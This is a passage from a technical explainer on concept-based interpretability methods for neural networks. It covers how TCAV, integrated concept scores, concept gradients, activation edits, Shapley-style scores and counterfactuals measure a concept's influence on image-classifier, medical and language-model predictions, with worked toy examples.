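where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the CAV and the network's own weights. If p is 0.9 and the two vectors coincide, the score is 0.4. At 45 degrees it is 0.2, and at 84 degrees it is about 0.004. A low score can therefore mean that the network does not use the concept, or that the CAV is a poor estimate of a direction that the network does use.

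Under the general formula, reversing the CAV changes the sign of both the distance covered and the gradient, so the score stays the same. A horizontal bar therefore scores −50 points whether the concept is named "vertical", which is absent, or "horizontal", which is present. Only the concept activation differs between the two cases. The scores also need not add up to the change in the output, because CAVs for related concepts overlap. If "striped" and "zebra" had the same vector, each would receive full credit for the same change.

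#### Tests with a known answer

Schrouff and colleagues compared ICS with TCAV on pairs of networks. In each pair, the concept was the target of the first network and irrelevant to the second. They subtracted the concept's score in the second network from its score in the first. For TCAV the ideal difference is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For orientation in the bar networks, TCAV's median differences in the three layers were 0, 0 and 1, each with a 95% interval from 0 to 1. The differences for ICS with a black baseline were between 0.33 and 0.42, with intervals no more than 0.12 wide.

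The second test used photographs of objects pasted at random onto unrelated scenes, so that one network could learn to recognise the object and another the scene. Its results depended heavily on the baseline. At the last layer of ResNet50, the differences for ICS ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 with a baseline that subtracted a large multiple of the CAV from the activations. They fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 with a black image, and to between 0.03 and 0.06 with the entropy-maximizing baseline. They were close to zero in some earlier layers.

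The high figures thus come from the baseline made by subtracting a multiple of the CAV, for which ICS is the drop in probability caused by that subtraction. The user has to choose the multiple, and Schrouff and colleagues did not work out how. They warn that a small multiple makes every score small and a large one makes every direction seem relevant. Still, the difference between the two networks did not shrink, as it would have if the large multiple had only inflated all scores alike.

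They suspect that the CAVs cause the weak results in early layers. Those layers have many more activations, and with few example pictures the classifier can separate the two sets along many different directions. In the bar network, when they reduced the number of examples per activation from 30 to 0.1, the difference for ICS fell from 45 to 15 percentage points. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example pictures helped in most layers.

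#### Photographs and people

Nobody knows the true scores for ordinary photographs, so these results are illustrations. Schrouff and colleagues scored five concepts in 100 pictures of zebras. TCAV gave "zigzagged" 0.0002 and "dotted" 0.176, which suggests that both counted against "zebra". The ICS scores of both concepts overlapped with those of vectors made meaningless by shuffling the labels of the concept examples. In three hand-picked pictures, stripes scored higher and "horse" scored lower the closer the zebra was to the camera.

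For pictures of basketball, TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey each a score of 1, while ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second. TCAV also gave 0.85 to gender and 0.91 to race, but their ICS scores were indistinguishable from those of meaningless vectors. Schrouff and colleagues say that this does not prove the network is unbiased. One reason for caution is that, by the formula with cos²θ, an inaccurate vector lowers an ICS score whether or not the network uses the concept. The classifier behind the race vector was right only 75% of the time, compared with about 99% for the objects.

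Schrouff and colleagues caution that intuitive results like these encourage confirmation bias, and that only tests with people can establish whether the scores are useful. In their user study, 78 machine-learning practitioners and researchers in three groups looked at images, some with an obvious zebra and others ambiguous. They said whether they would label each image "zebra" and whether they expected a particular network to do so. The second question tests whether people can predict the network's answers for one class, not whether they know which change would alter those answers.

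### Predicting kidney injury from medical records

Many of the same researchers had already scored concepts in a setting where someone might act on the explanation. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next, on the hourly records of 47,296 intensive-care patients. The network predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. It gave a patient who would develop the injury a higher risk than one who would not about 80% of the time.

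They computed two scores at every hour. To score a concept's presence, they measured how well the direction of the change in activations over the previous 24 hours matched the CAV. To score its influence, they took the directional derivative of the predicted probability. They note that a derivative of zero means that a small change in the concept would not affect the output at that point, and that it does not show whether the concept is present.

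The first concept was kidney injury itself, used as a check. In one patient, its presence began to rise along with the predicted risk about 48 hours before the injury. Its influence was positive in all the samples, as expected for a concept that nearly coincides with the target.

The concept for NSAIDs, painkillers such as ibuprofen that can harm the kidneys, gave a weaker signal, with a small influence and no clear pattern. The concept examples were patients with kidney injury who had received an NSAID, and the comparison group had kidney injury but had not received one. Mincu and colleagues could not tell whether the network made little use of information about the drug or the vector represented it badly. For one patient who received an NSAID and did not develop kidney injury, the concept's presence rose at the same time as a false alarm, which suggests a reason for the error but does not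 establish it.

No vector for the patient's sex separated the two groups better than chance. Mincu and colleagues do not conclude that the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window may have been wrong.

Saturation affects these records as well. The network's last step converts a number into a probability p along a curve with slope p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the directional derivative is smallest for patients whose predicted probability is near 0 or 1. Mincu and colleagues therefore suggest computing the scores when the risk crosses an alarm threshold. They also suggest using integrated gradients to explain single predictions, as ICS later did.

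Mincu and colleagues used concepts partly to help doctors decide what to do. Rankings of single measurements put creatinine and urea in the blood near the top. Both are closely tied to how doctors diagnose kidney injury, so they indicate the damage rather than its cause and give a doctor nothing to act on. Mincu and colleagues propose concepts such as dehydration, for which treatment could prevent the injury. However, they selected patients who had received the painkiller before the injury without knowing whether the drug had caused it. A high score would therefore have shown that the predicted risk responds to a pattern associated with the drug, but not that withholding the drug protects the kidneys. They leave it to future work to find out whether such explanations improve outcomes for patients.

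### Concepts that are not linear

All the scores so far use one fixed direction. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace it with a function g that returns the strength of the concept at any point of the latent space. In practice, g is a copy of the original network that they have trained further to predict the concept. Its gradient ∇g points in the direction in which the concept grows fastest at that point, and this direction can differ from one input to the next. For a single concept, the score is

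CG = (∇g · ∇f) / ‖∇g‖²,

where f is the model's output and ‖∇g‖ is the length of ∇g. It estimates how much the output changes per unit of the concept when the activations take the shortest route to more of it.

In the earlier example with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), no straight line separated the striped animals from the plain ones. The function g = x₁x₂ separates them, because it is 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 1) at a tiger and (−1, −1) at a zebra. If the zebra logit is −x₁ − x₂, its gradient is (−1, −1) everywhere. The score for "striped" is then 2/2 = 1 at a zebra and −2/2 = −1 at a tiger. Making the input more striped therefore raises the zebra logit at a zebra and lowers it at a tiger, which no single vector could express.

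If g is linear, ∇g is the same everywhere and the score equals the directional derivative along the CAV, up to a scaling factor. The factor matters when concepts have different units, because a step of length one along its CAV may be a large change for one concept and a small change for another. Bai and colleagues construct a network in which this makes the CAV score reverse the order of two concepts, but they found that the scaling had little effect in trained image networks.

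In a small artificial task with sine functions, where the true gradients were known, Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best CAV. Another test used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour. Each method ranked the attributes for each photograph by score, and the test measured the share of the photograph's labelled attributes that appeared in the top 30. Concept Gradient found about 98% in each of three networks, while CAVs found between 61% and 73%.

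The bird test is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The labels record which attributes the bird has, so a score that measured only whether an attribute was present, without taking the network's output into account, could also do well. Agreement with the labels suggests that the explanations are plausible, but it does not establish that the network used those attributes.

When concepts overlap, their scores also depend on whether they are scored separately or together. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, the first concept is x₁ and the second is x₁ + 0.1x₂. Scored separately, they get 1 and about 1.09. Scored together, they get −9 and 10, because the output equals −9 times the first concept plus 10 times the second. The joint score measures how the output changes when one concept changes and the other stays fixed, which is close to the definition of reliance. On the bird photographs, joint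 scoring found only 31% of the labelled attributes in the top 30. Bai and colleagues prefer the separate scores because they match human judgement better, which makes them more readable but isn't evidence that they are more faithful.

A further test used the records of 1,700 heart-attack patients. One model predicted death from 112 measurements, and others predicted complications from the same measurements. A repeated heart attack scored 3.5 and chronic heart failure 3.3, while chest pain after the attack scored −1.4. These scores broadly agree with the medical literature, but a tear in the heart muscle, which is usually fatal, scored lower than an irregular heartbeat (1.6 against 2.3). The comparison also assumes that the model has learned the true risks, which it may not have.

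The score depends on how well g captures the concept and on how g was obtained. In one comparison at the input layer, a concept model with the same design as the bird classifier found 87% of the attributes, while two models with other designs found 54% and 49%. Because Concept Gradient is a gradient, it describes only small changes, so in the three-concept example it would give stripes a score of zero, as the CAV does.

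### Tracing a score back to places in the input

A score for "striped" is easier to check if the viewer can see which part of the image it came from. The simplest map shows the concept activation for each patch of the image. For a finer map, one can treat the concept activation as the network's output and attribute it to the pixels. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) does this with integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over 50 to 300 points on the path from a black image to the input.

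Such maps show where the network detected the concept. In the three-concept example, the map for grass would light up across the whole field, although grass adds nothing to the logit. A map of the concept's influence also has to include the step from the concept to the output. With gradients, the chain rule gives the part of a pixel's effect that passes through the direction v as

(∇h(z)·v) × (change in v·z per unit change in the pixel).

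The second factor determines the pattern of the map, and the first, the concept's directional derivative, multiplies the whole map. (In a layer with separate activations for each patch, each patch has its own first factor.) The first factor is zero for grass, and also for stripes because of saturation, so both maps are blank. The map therefore has the same weakness as the score it is based on.

*Concept relevance propagation*, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, divides up the output instead of multiplying gradients. It builds on *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which treats the logit as the total relevance and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. To explain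 a single concept, the method stops at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of the internal filter that stands for the concept and sets the relevance of all other filters to zero. The relevance it keeps is the concept's score for that prediction. Passing this relevance back to the pixels produces a heatmap of which parts of the image contributed to the output through that concept.

Visual-TCAV, which De Santis, Campi and colleagues published in 2024, works with CAVs instead of single filters. It uses the CAV to map where the network recognises the concept, and a generalisation of integrated gradients to estimate how much the concept contributed to a class. *ConEx* (2026) also draws concept maps from CAVs, but finds the concepts of each class automatically. It computes each CAV as the difference between the mean for that concept's examples and the mean for examples of the other concepts.

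The choice of target vector affects how accurate an attribution map is. A CAV is a global vector averaged over many examples, so it may fit a particular picture poorly. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) instead uses the mean of the activations where the concept signal is strongest in the input, such as at a few image patches or a few words. In tests with a language model that also accepts images, this target located concepts in photographs and essays at least as accurately as the global vector did, with all nine attribution methods. The tests compared the maps with regions that people had marked as containing the concept, so they measure how well a map finds the concept, not whether the output depended on it.

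## Scoring a concept by removing, adding or exchanging it

A gradient predicts how the output would respond to a slight change in a concept. An activation edit measures the response directly. An analyst takes the activations z of one input, changes them along the concept direction v, runs the later layers h on the result and compares the new output with the old one.

The edit that removes a concept subtracts the *projection* of z on v, which is the part of z that lies along v. If v has length one, the edited activations are

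z′ = z − (v·z)v.

The concept activation v·z′ is now 0, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. The concept score is the drop in the logit, h(z) − h(z′). The analyst can also set the concept activation to some value t other than 0:

z′ = z + (t − v·z)v.

Setting t above its present value adds more of the concept, and setting it to a value measured on a different input exchanges one input's concept activation for another's. Chen and colleagues make this exchange when they shuffle the values on one axis of a whitened layer among the test images.

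In the earlier example with three concepts, the photograph had activations of 3 for stripes, 2 for mane and 5 for grass, and its logit was 2·min(a, 1) + 0.5·b = 3. Five edits give these results:

| Edit | New logit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove stripes | 1 | −2 |
| Remove mane | 2 | −1 |
| Remove grass | 3 | 0 |
| Raise stripes from 3 to 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Exchange stripes for another photograph's value of 0.5 | 2 | −1 |

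The removal scores of 2, 1 and 0 equal the integrated gradients from zero because the directions are at right angles and each concept adds to the logit separately. If either condition fails, removal scores are harder to interpret.

### Deleting a coefficient or editing the activations

With CRAFT, the factorisation method of Fel and colleagues, one can also remove a concept by setting its coefficient (the amount of it in the picture) to zero, rebuilding the activations from the remaining concepts and running the later layers on them.

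In the earlier factorisation example, the activations (2, 1, 3) were 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1). If the first direction represents dirt and the second represents ski pants, deleting the dirt coefficient leaves (0, 1, 1), which is one unit of ski pants. Subtracting the projection on the dirt direction instead removes (2.5, 0, 2.5) and leaves (−0.5, 1, 0.5). The subtraction removes 2.5 units of dirt from a picture that contained only 2, because ski pants also raise the third activation and the projection counts part of that as dirt.

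Deleting coefficients has its own drawback, because the factorisation rarely reproduces the activations exactly. If the picture's activations were (2, 1, 4), the best coefficients would be 2.33 and 1.33, which give (2.33, 1.33, 3.67). Using this reconstruction in place of the activations could change the output even if no concept is deleted, so a fair score compares the output after deletion with the output for the reconstruction. For this reason, *Contrastive Concept Importance* edits activations directly as well as deleting coefficients.

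Direct edits have more trouble with overlapping directions. Suppose "striped" is (1, 0) and "zigzagged" is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. A photograph with activations (2, 1) has a concept activation of 2 for both. Removing stripes leaves (0, 1), which lowers the zigzag activation to 0.8. This drop of 1.2 equals the cosine times the stripe activation removed. If the logit were the zigzag activation alone, stripes would receive a score of 1.2.

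Removing the two concepts one after the other doesn't work either. Subtracting the projection on "zigzagged" from (0, 1) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which changes the stripe activation from 0 to −0.48. To remove several concepts together, *Contrastive Concept Importance* subtracts the projection on their *span*, the set of all combinations of their directions.

### Activations that the network never produces

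Many networks replace every negative activation with zero, so no picture could produce the activations (−0.5, 1, 0.5) in them. The later layers never received such activations during training, so the output may change because of the unfamiliar combination rather than the absence of dirt.

This can happen even when the direction is right. In the table of four photographs used to explain CAVs, the bright striped photograph was at (3, 2) and the correct direction for stripes was (1, 0). Subtracting the projection onto that direction removes the whole first activation, most of which came from brightness, and moves the photograph to (0, 2). None of the photographs is near that point.

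The pairs of directions that Doumanoglou and colleagues proposed avoid the error if both directions in a pair are accurate. The decoding direction gives this photograph a stripe strength of 1, and subtracting one unit of the encoding direction (1, 0) gives (2, 2), the activations of the bright plain photograph. A removal test therefore needs both a good direction and a good estimate of how much of the concept is present.

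### When either of two concepts is enough

Removal can also miss a concept that has a substitute. Suppose a network recognises zebras by their stripes or their mane, whichever is clearer, so that its output is max(a, b), where a and b measure how clear the stripes and the mane are. If a = b = 1, removing either concept alone leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, although removing both lowers the output to 0.

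*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, resolve this by averaging each concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be added. With neither concept present, the output is 0. If stripes are added first, they raise it to 1 and the mane then adds nothing. If the mane is added first, the reverse happens. Each concept therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.5.

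For m concepts, the Shapley value of concept i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other concepts, |S| is the number of concepts in S, and F(S) is the output when only the concepts in S are present. With two concepts, both weights are ½, so the score for stripes is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5.

These values add up to the total change in the output, but they do not predict the effect of removing a particular concept. If the network needed both concepts, its output would be min(a, b), and removing either would lower it from 1 to 0. The Shapley values would again be 0.5 each. Someone who wants to know whether removing only stripes would change the output also needs the removal score, which is 0 for the first network and 1 for the second.

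Shapley values also depend on which concepts are on the list. If the list gained a third concept that is sufficient by itself, each of the three would get 1/3. Each extra concept also doubles the number of sets to evaluate. An exact calculation is feasible for ten concepts, which have 1,024 sets, but not for fifty, which have more than a thousand trillion.

CRAFT scores concepts by random changes instead. Fel and colleagues multiply each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, run the later layers and repeat this many times. A concept's *total Sobol index* compares the variance it causes with the variance of the output:

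Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y).

Here Y is the output and M₋ᵢ is the set of random multipliers for the other concepts. The numerator is the average variance of Y when those multipliers stay fixed and only the multiplier for concept i changes.

For the photograph with three concepts, stripes cause a variance of 1/3 and the mane causes 1/12, so their indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The index for grass is 0. For max(a, b) with a = b = 1, each concept has an index of 0.6, so this method also detects both. These indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the variance that the two concepts cause together. Because variance is never negative, an index cannot show whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

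Fel and colleagues chose this score because they expected gradients to become noisier the further a layer is from the output. They ranked the concepts of a class by Sobol index and by TCAV score, then deleted or inserted concepts in each order. On more than 100,000 images, the output changed faster with the Sobol ranking, including when they factorised the activations in other ways. The comparison somewhat favours the Sobol indices, because both the test and the indices shrink coefficients, while TCAV uses only the signs of derivatives.

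### How much of the prediction the concepts account for

All of these scores divide credit among the concepts on a list, but the list may leave out much of what the network uses. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) measure how much of a model's accuracy remains when its later layers receive only information about the listed concepts. They call this *completeness*, which differs from the completeness of integrated gradients.

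They measure how closely each part of the input matches each concept and set weak matches to zero. They then train a small network to turn these values back into activations, and feed those to the model's own later layers. The completeness of the concept set is

(accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing).

A model classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9, and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the concepts alone give an accuracy of about 0.89. However, the small network can exploit correlations in the data, so high completeness does not prove that the model relies on the concepts as named.

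Their score for each concept, *ConceptSHAP*, applies the Shapley formula to completeness instead of the output. It can detect concepts that matter only in combination, as in the model that answers "yes" when the number of heads in a row of coin flips is odd. With ten coins, completeness is 1 for the full set and 0 for any set missing a coin. The last coin added therefore gets all the credit, and each coin is last in a tenth of the possible orders, so each scores 0.1.

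Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find directions. Their training favours directions from which the later layers can recover the right answer, and also requires the input patches closest to each direction to resemble it. They tested this on artificial images with 15 possible shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People shown the patches closest to each direction identified all five of these shapes with this method, and between 2.75 and 3.9 on average with the four alternatives.

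In the film reviews, a concept of blunt criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful", scored 0.280. A milder negative concept, with words such as "not" and "even", scored 0.306, and two mostly positive concepts scored 0.174 and 0.141. To test the concepts, Yeh and colleagues added five typical passages for one concept to the end of every test review. The average prediction score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with the blunt criticism but only to 0.364 with the milder concept, and it rose to 0.594 and 0.678 with the positive concepts.

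So blunt criticism moved the predictions more, although its ConceptSHAP score was lower. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that blunt criticism cannot explain. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to accuracy over a dataset, which can differ from the effect of adding the concept to one review. Explaining a single prediction requires F(S) in the Shapley formula to be the output for that input.

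#### Concepts with several directions

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) gives each prediction a set of scores that add up to the logit. It clusters activations and represents each cluster by its main directions, so a concept can occupy a plane or a larger *subspace* instead of a single line. It then splits an input's activations into one part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers.

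If the layer is the last one before the output, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and each part contributes to it separately. In the toy network at the start, the activations were (2, 0, 1), the weights for "zebra" were (1.5, −1, 0.5) and the constant was −0.5. If "striped" occupies the plane of the first two activations, it contributes 2 × 1.5 + 0 × (−1) = 3. The remainder contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and adding the constant of −0.5 gives the logit of 3.

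The contributions would add up exactly even for randomly chosen subspaces, because the remainder includes whatever the concepts leave out. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are the right ones, but a large remainder suggests that the list of concepts is incomplete.

People also have to be able to recognise the concepts, so *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) changes how the method finds them. It cuts each picture into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts, and runs the classifier on each region while limiting the influence of the surrounding pixels. It then clusters the regions and scores the resulting subspaces as before.

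They compared the new version with the original and with ACE, an older method that clusters image segments and scores them with TCAV. In a study, 41 participants each saw a picture with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region belonged to. The region and the concepts always came from the same method.

| Method | Correct choices | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
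| New version | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Original version | 31.2% | 50.3% |

Chance was 20%. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants who scored below that, which probably raised all three figures. Participants recognised half of the original version's concepts but often could not tell them apart, because many concepts for the same class looked alike.

Grobrügge and colleagues also masked regions of 500 pictures from ten classes, starting with the concept that had the highest local score. The classifier's accuracy fell faster when the new version's scores set the order than when those of ACE or the original did. When they started from a fully masked picture and revealed the concepts in the same order, the new version did at least as well as the original. Their scores require the logits to be a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so using an earlier layer would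 require approximating the rest of the network with a linear model.

### Searching for a change that corrects a mistake

A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to be different. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) presents a method for explaining misclassified inputs this way. It searches for the combination of concept changes that would alter the prediction, rather than removing one concept at a time. The method needs the correct label, so it explains known mistakes rather than predictions whose correctness is still in doubt.

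The search has four steps:

1. Learn a CAV for each concept. Abid and colleagues collected 100 pictures with and 100 without each of 170 concepts, and kept the 168 whose classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on new pictures.
2. Multiply each vector by the largest amount of the concept in its example pictures. Adding one unit of "redness" then means adding the largest amount of redness seen there.
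3. Set limits for each concept. The search may not add a concept that the picture already contains, remove one that it lacks, or go beyond the range in the examples.
4. Find the weights w that make the correct label most likely while keeping the changes few and small.

If C is the table of scaled concept vectors, the search minimises

L(y, h(z + wC)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂,

where L is a loss that falls as the probability of the correct label y rises. The term |w|₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes most of them to zero. The term |w|₂ is the length of the list of weights, and it discourages large ones. After each step of the search, the algorithm moves any weight that has crossed its limit back to the limit. The final weights are the concept scores.

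Abid and colleagues give the example of a zebra image that a network classified as an African crocodile with a probability of 78%. In their presentation of the method, "field" scores 0.43 and "water" scores −0.79. More field and less water would therefore make "zebra" more likely, which suggests training the network on zebras in more varied surroundings.

The limits keep the explanation from proposing changes that make no sense for the picture. Abid and colleagues trained a network on pictures of dogs that were always near water or on a bed, then examined pictures of dogs that it misclassified. The method proposed adding water to a picture that already showed water, until the limits were applied and the score for water dropped. But the limits apply to each concept separately, so the search can still combine amounts of different concepts that never occur together in a real picture.

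#### Tests with planted correlations

To test whether the scores identify the right concept, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks with a known flaw. Each learned to recognise five animals from 750 pictures in which one animal always appeared with the same object or setting. In one case, every dog was in snow. They then explained 50 mistakes on pictures of that animal without the object or setting, and checked whether the missing concept was among the three with the highest scores.

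| Method | Planted concept in top three | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% | 1.85 |
| Adding one concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| Directional derivative | 0.3% | 76.5 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

CoCoX is an earlier counterfactual method, which Abid and colleagues had to implement from its description. The directional derivative did no better than chance, although it used the same vectors as the method that adds one concept at a time, so the difference must come from the step size. A derivative describes a very small step of the same length for every concept, while the edit adds the largest amount seen of each one. The counterfactual method named the concept in only 4% of cases when applied to a network without a planted correlation, which suggests that it wasn't simply picking concepts associated with the animal.

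Searching over all concepts together, rather than adding one at a time, made little difference on average but a large difference in some cases. For dogs that always appeared with a chair, the joint search found the chair in 98% of mistakes, compared with 36% when adding one concept at a time. The full method's lowest rates were 70% for dogs on grass and 76% for dogs on sand.

A high score does not show how much the flaw affected the network. The network trained on dogs in snow recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs without snow, so the missing snow plausibly explains most of its mistakes. The network trained on elephants with buildings recognised 82% of elephants with a building and 72% of those without. The building made much less difference than the snow, yet the method returned "building" for every mistake. Adding a building would apparently correct the output in these cases, but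 its absence may not have caused the mistake.

Abid and colleagues also weakened the planted correlations, and the method still found the concept in most of the 20 cases when only about 20% of the training pictures contained it. When they removed the planted concept from the list, the method returned related ones. With "bed" missing, the top five were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard". With "snow" missing, they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", and a user would be unlikely to guess from these that snow was the problem.

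#### Skin photographs and X-rays

The method also produced plausible results for medical images, where nobody had introduced the flaw deliberately. A network for classifying skin conditions was trained on 259 pictures of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin tones and 24 on the darkest. For 23 of 24 misclassified test pictures of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. Another network was trained to detect a collapsed lung using only frontal X-rays. For all 150 misclassified side views that Abid and colleagues examined, "lateral view" had the most negative score.

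A negative score for dark skin means that an edit towards lighter skin in the latent space would help the network. Someone could respond by collecting more pictures of dark skin, but the score alone does not specify that remedy. Some explanations for skin photographs also named "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concept vectors and skin textures for which they had no concept, and expect users to discard such results. This is harder when the irrelevant concept is a plausible medical sign.

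### Why one class rather than another

For a mistake or a close decision, people often want to know why the network preferred one class to another. *Contrastive Concept Importance*, published in July 2026, divides the *margin*, the difference between the two classes' logits, among CRAFT's concepts. It computes the scores by integrated gradients, starting from zero for every concept.

Suppose a concept adds 3 to the logit for "beagle" and 4 to the logit for "English foxhound". Its score for the pair is 3 − 4 = −1, so it favours the foxhound even though it also raises the logit for "beagle". The method also reports the two parts separately, because a score near zero can mean that the concept affects neither class or that it affects both equally.

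The experiments used ten concepts for each class, taken from the layer before the output of a standard image classifier. One of the beagle concepts had a strongly negative score against the foxhound. Several others raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out. When the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confused with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

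To test the ranking, the researchers removed the top two concepts for each of 202 class pairs and measured the change in the margin. They then subtracted the change from removing two concepts chosen at random or by their importance for one class alone. The difference, which they call the *deletion lift*, was positive when the comparison was with random concepts. The advantage over choosing by importance for one class was clearest for concepts that favoured the alternative class.

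For the 202 pairs, the researchers edited the activations directly. This is more informative than deleting coefficients, because at the layer before the output, deleting a coefficient lowers the reconstruction's margin by exactly the concept's score, so the test mostly confirms the arithmetic. The researchers still advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the factorisation loses information, and put more trust in the ranking and the signs.

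They also checked whether the concepts were specific to the pair. After removing the top two, they compared the change in the margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else, and computed

specificity = change in margin / (change in margin + change in broader contrast).

If both change by 1, the specificity is 0.5. For beagles and foxhounds, specificity was lower for narrow groups such as dogs, because the concepts were also evidence that the animal was a dog. Across 12 target classes, specificity tended to be higher when the alternative was less similar to the target. So the concepts that distinguish two very similar classes may be hard to separate from what the classes share.

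### Simple models fitted to altered inputs

Most of the edits so far require access to the network's activations. A *surrogate* method instead changes the input and fits a simpler model to the network's responses. LIME, the best-known example, hides different parts of a picture and records the output each time. It then fits the simpler model, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and the model's coefficients show which parts mattered.

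CAVLI (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) combines LIME with CAVs. It scores a concept by how much the regions that matter to the prediction overlap with those associated with the concept. Overlap is weaker evidence than an edit, because a region can contain both the concept and something else that the network used.

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) use a surrogate to check the concepts themselves. They alter regions of retinal photographs and measure a system's resulting scores for concepts such as lesions and blood vessels. They then fit a surrogate made of many decision trees to these scores, again giving more weight to photographs close to the original. For concepts from MedSAM, a network that outlines structures in medical images, the surrogate explained about 85% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.8503).

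That figure measures how well the surrogate imitates the concept detector near those photographs, not how much a diagnosis depends on the concepts. Reliability also varied by concept. MedSAM located concepts more accurately, but the explanations from a vision-language model were more faithful for blood vessels.

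## Explaining a single output of a language model

A language model produces text one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Explaining a single output therefore means explaining why the model produced one token, such as "Austin" after "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

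The scores used for image classifiers also apply to language models, but there is much more to score. The model computes a separate list of activations for each token of the prompt at each layer, so a concept may matter at one token but not at the next. *Attention* layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token's activations separately. Nobody can list in advance all the concepts that might affect the next word of any given text, so researchers often let an algorithm find the directions, sometimes millions of them, and then work out what each one stands for.

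### An attribution graph for one prompt

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explained why Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas and then recalls its capital, or has memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. Their explanation is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the concepts involved in one output, with arrows showing what each concept contributes to the others and to the output.

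Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLP layers using units that are easier to interpret. Only a few of these units, called *features*, are above zero for any token, as in a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations.

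Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the activations at one layer, and decoder vectors, which it adds to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. (Doumanoglou and colleagues swap these terms, measuring a concept with a decoding direction and adding it with an encoding direction.) The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

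Together with the original attention layers, the transcoder forms a *replacement model*. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information flows between tokens, at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The corrected model then has the same activations and logits as the original for this prompt, though it may compute them differently.

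With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The weight of the arrow from a source feature s to a target t is

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is the change in the input to t per unit of a. This is gradient times activation, with another feature in place of the logit. The weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its input.

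Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the ones with the least influence on the output. Suppose a much simplified graph has these weights:

| Target | Arrows into it |
|---|---|
| Logit for "Austin" | 3 from "say Austin", 1 from "Dallas" |
| "say Austin" | 2 from "Texas", 1 from "say a capital", 1 from an error node |
| "Texas" | 2 from "Dallas" |
| "say a capital" | 1 from "capital" |

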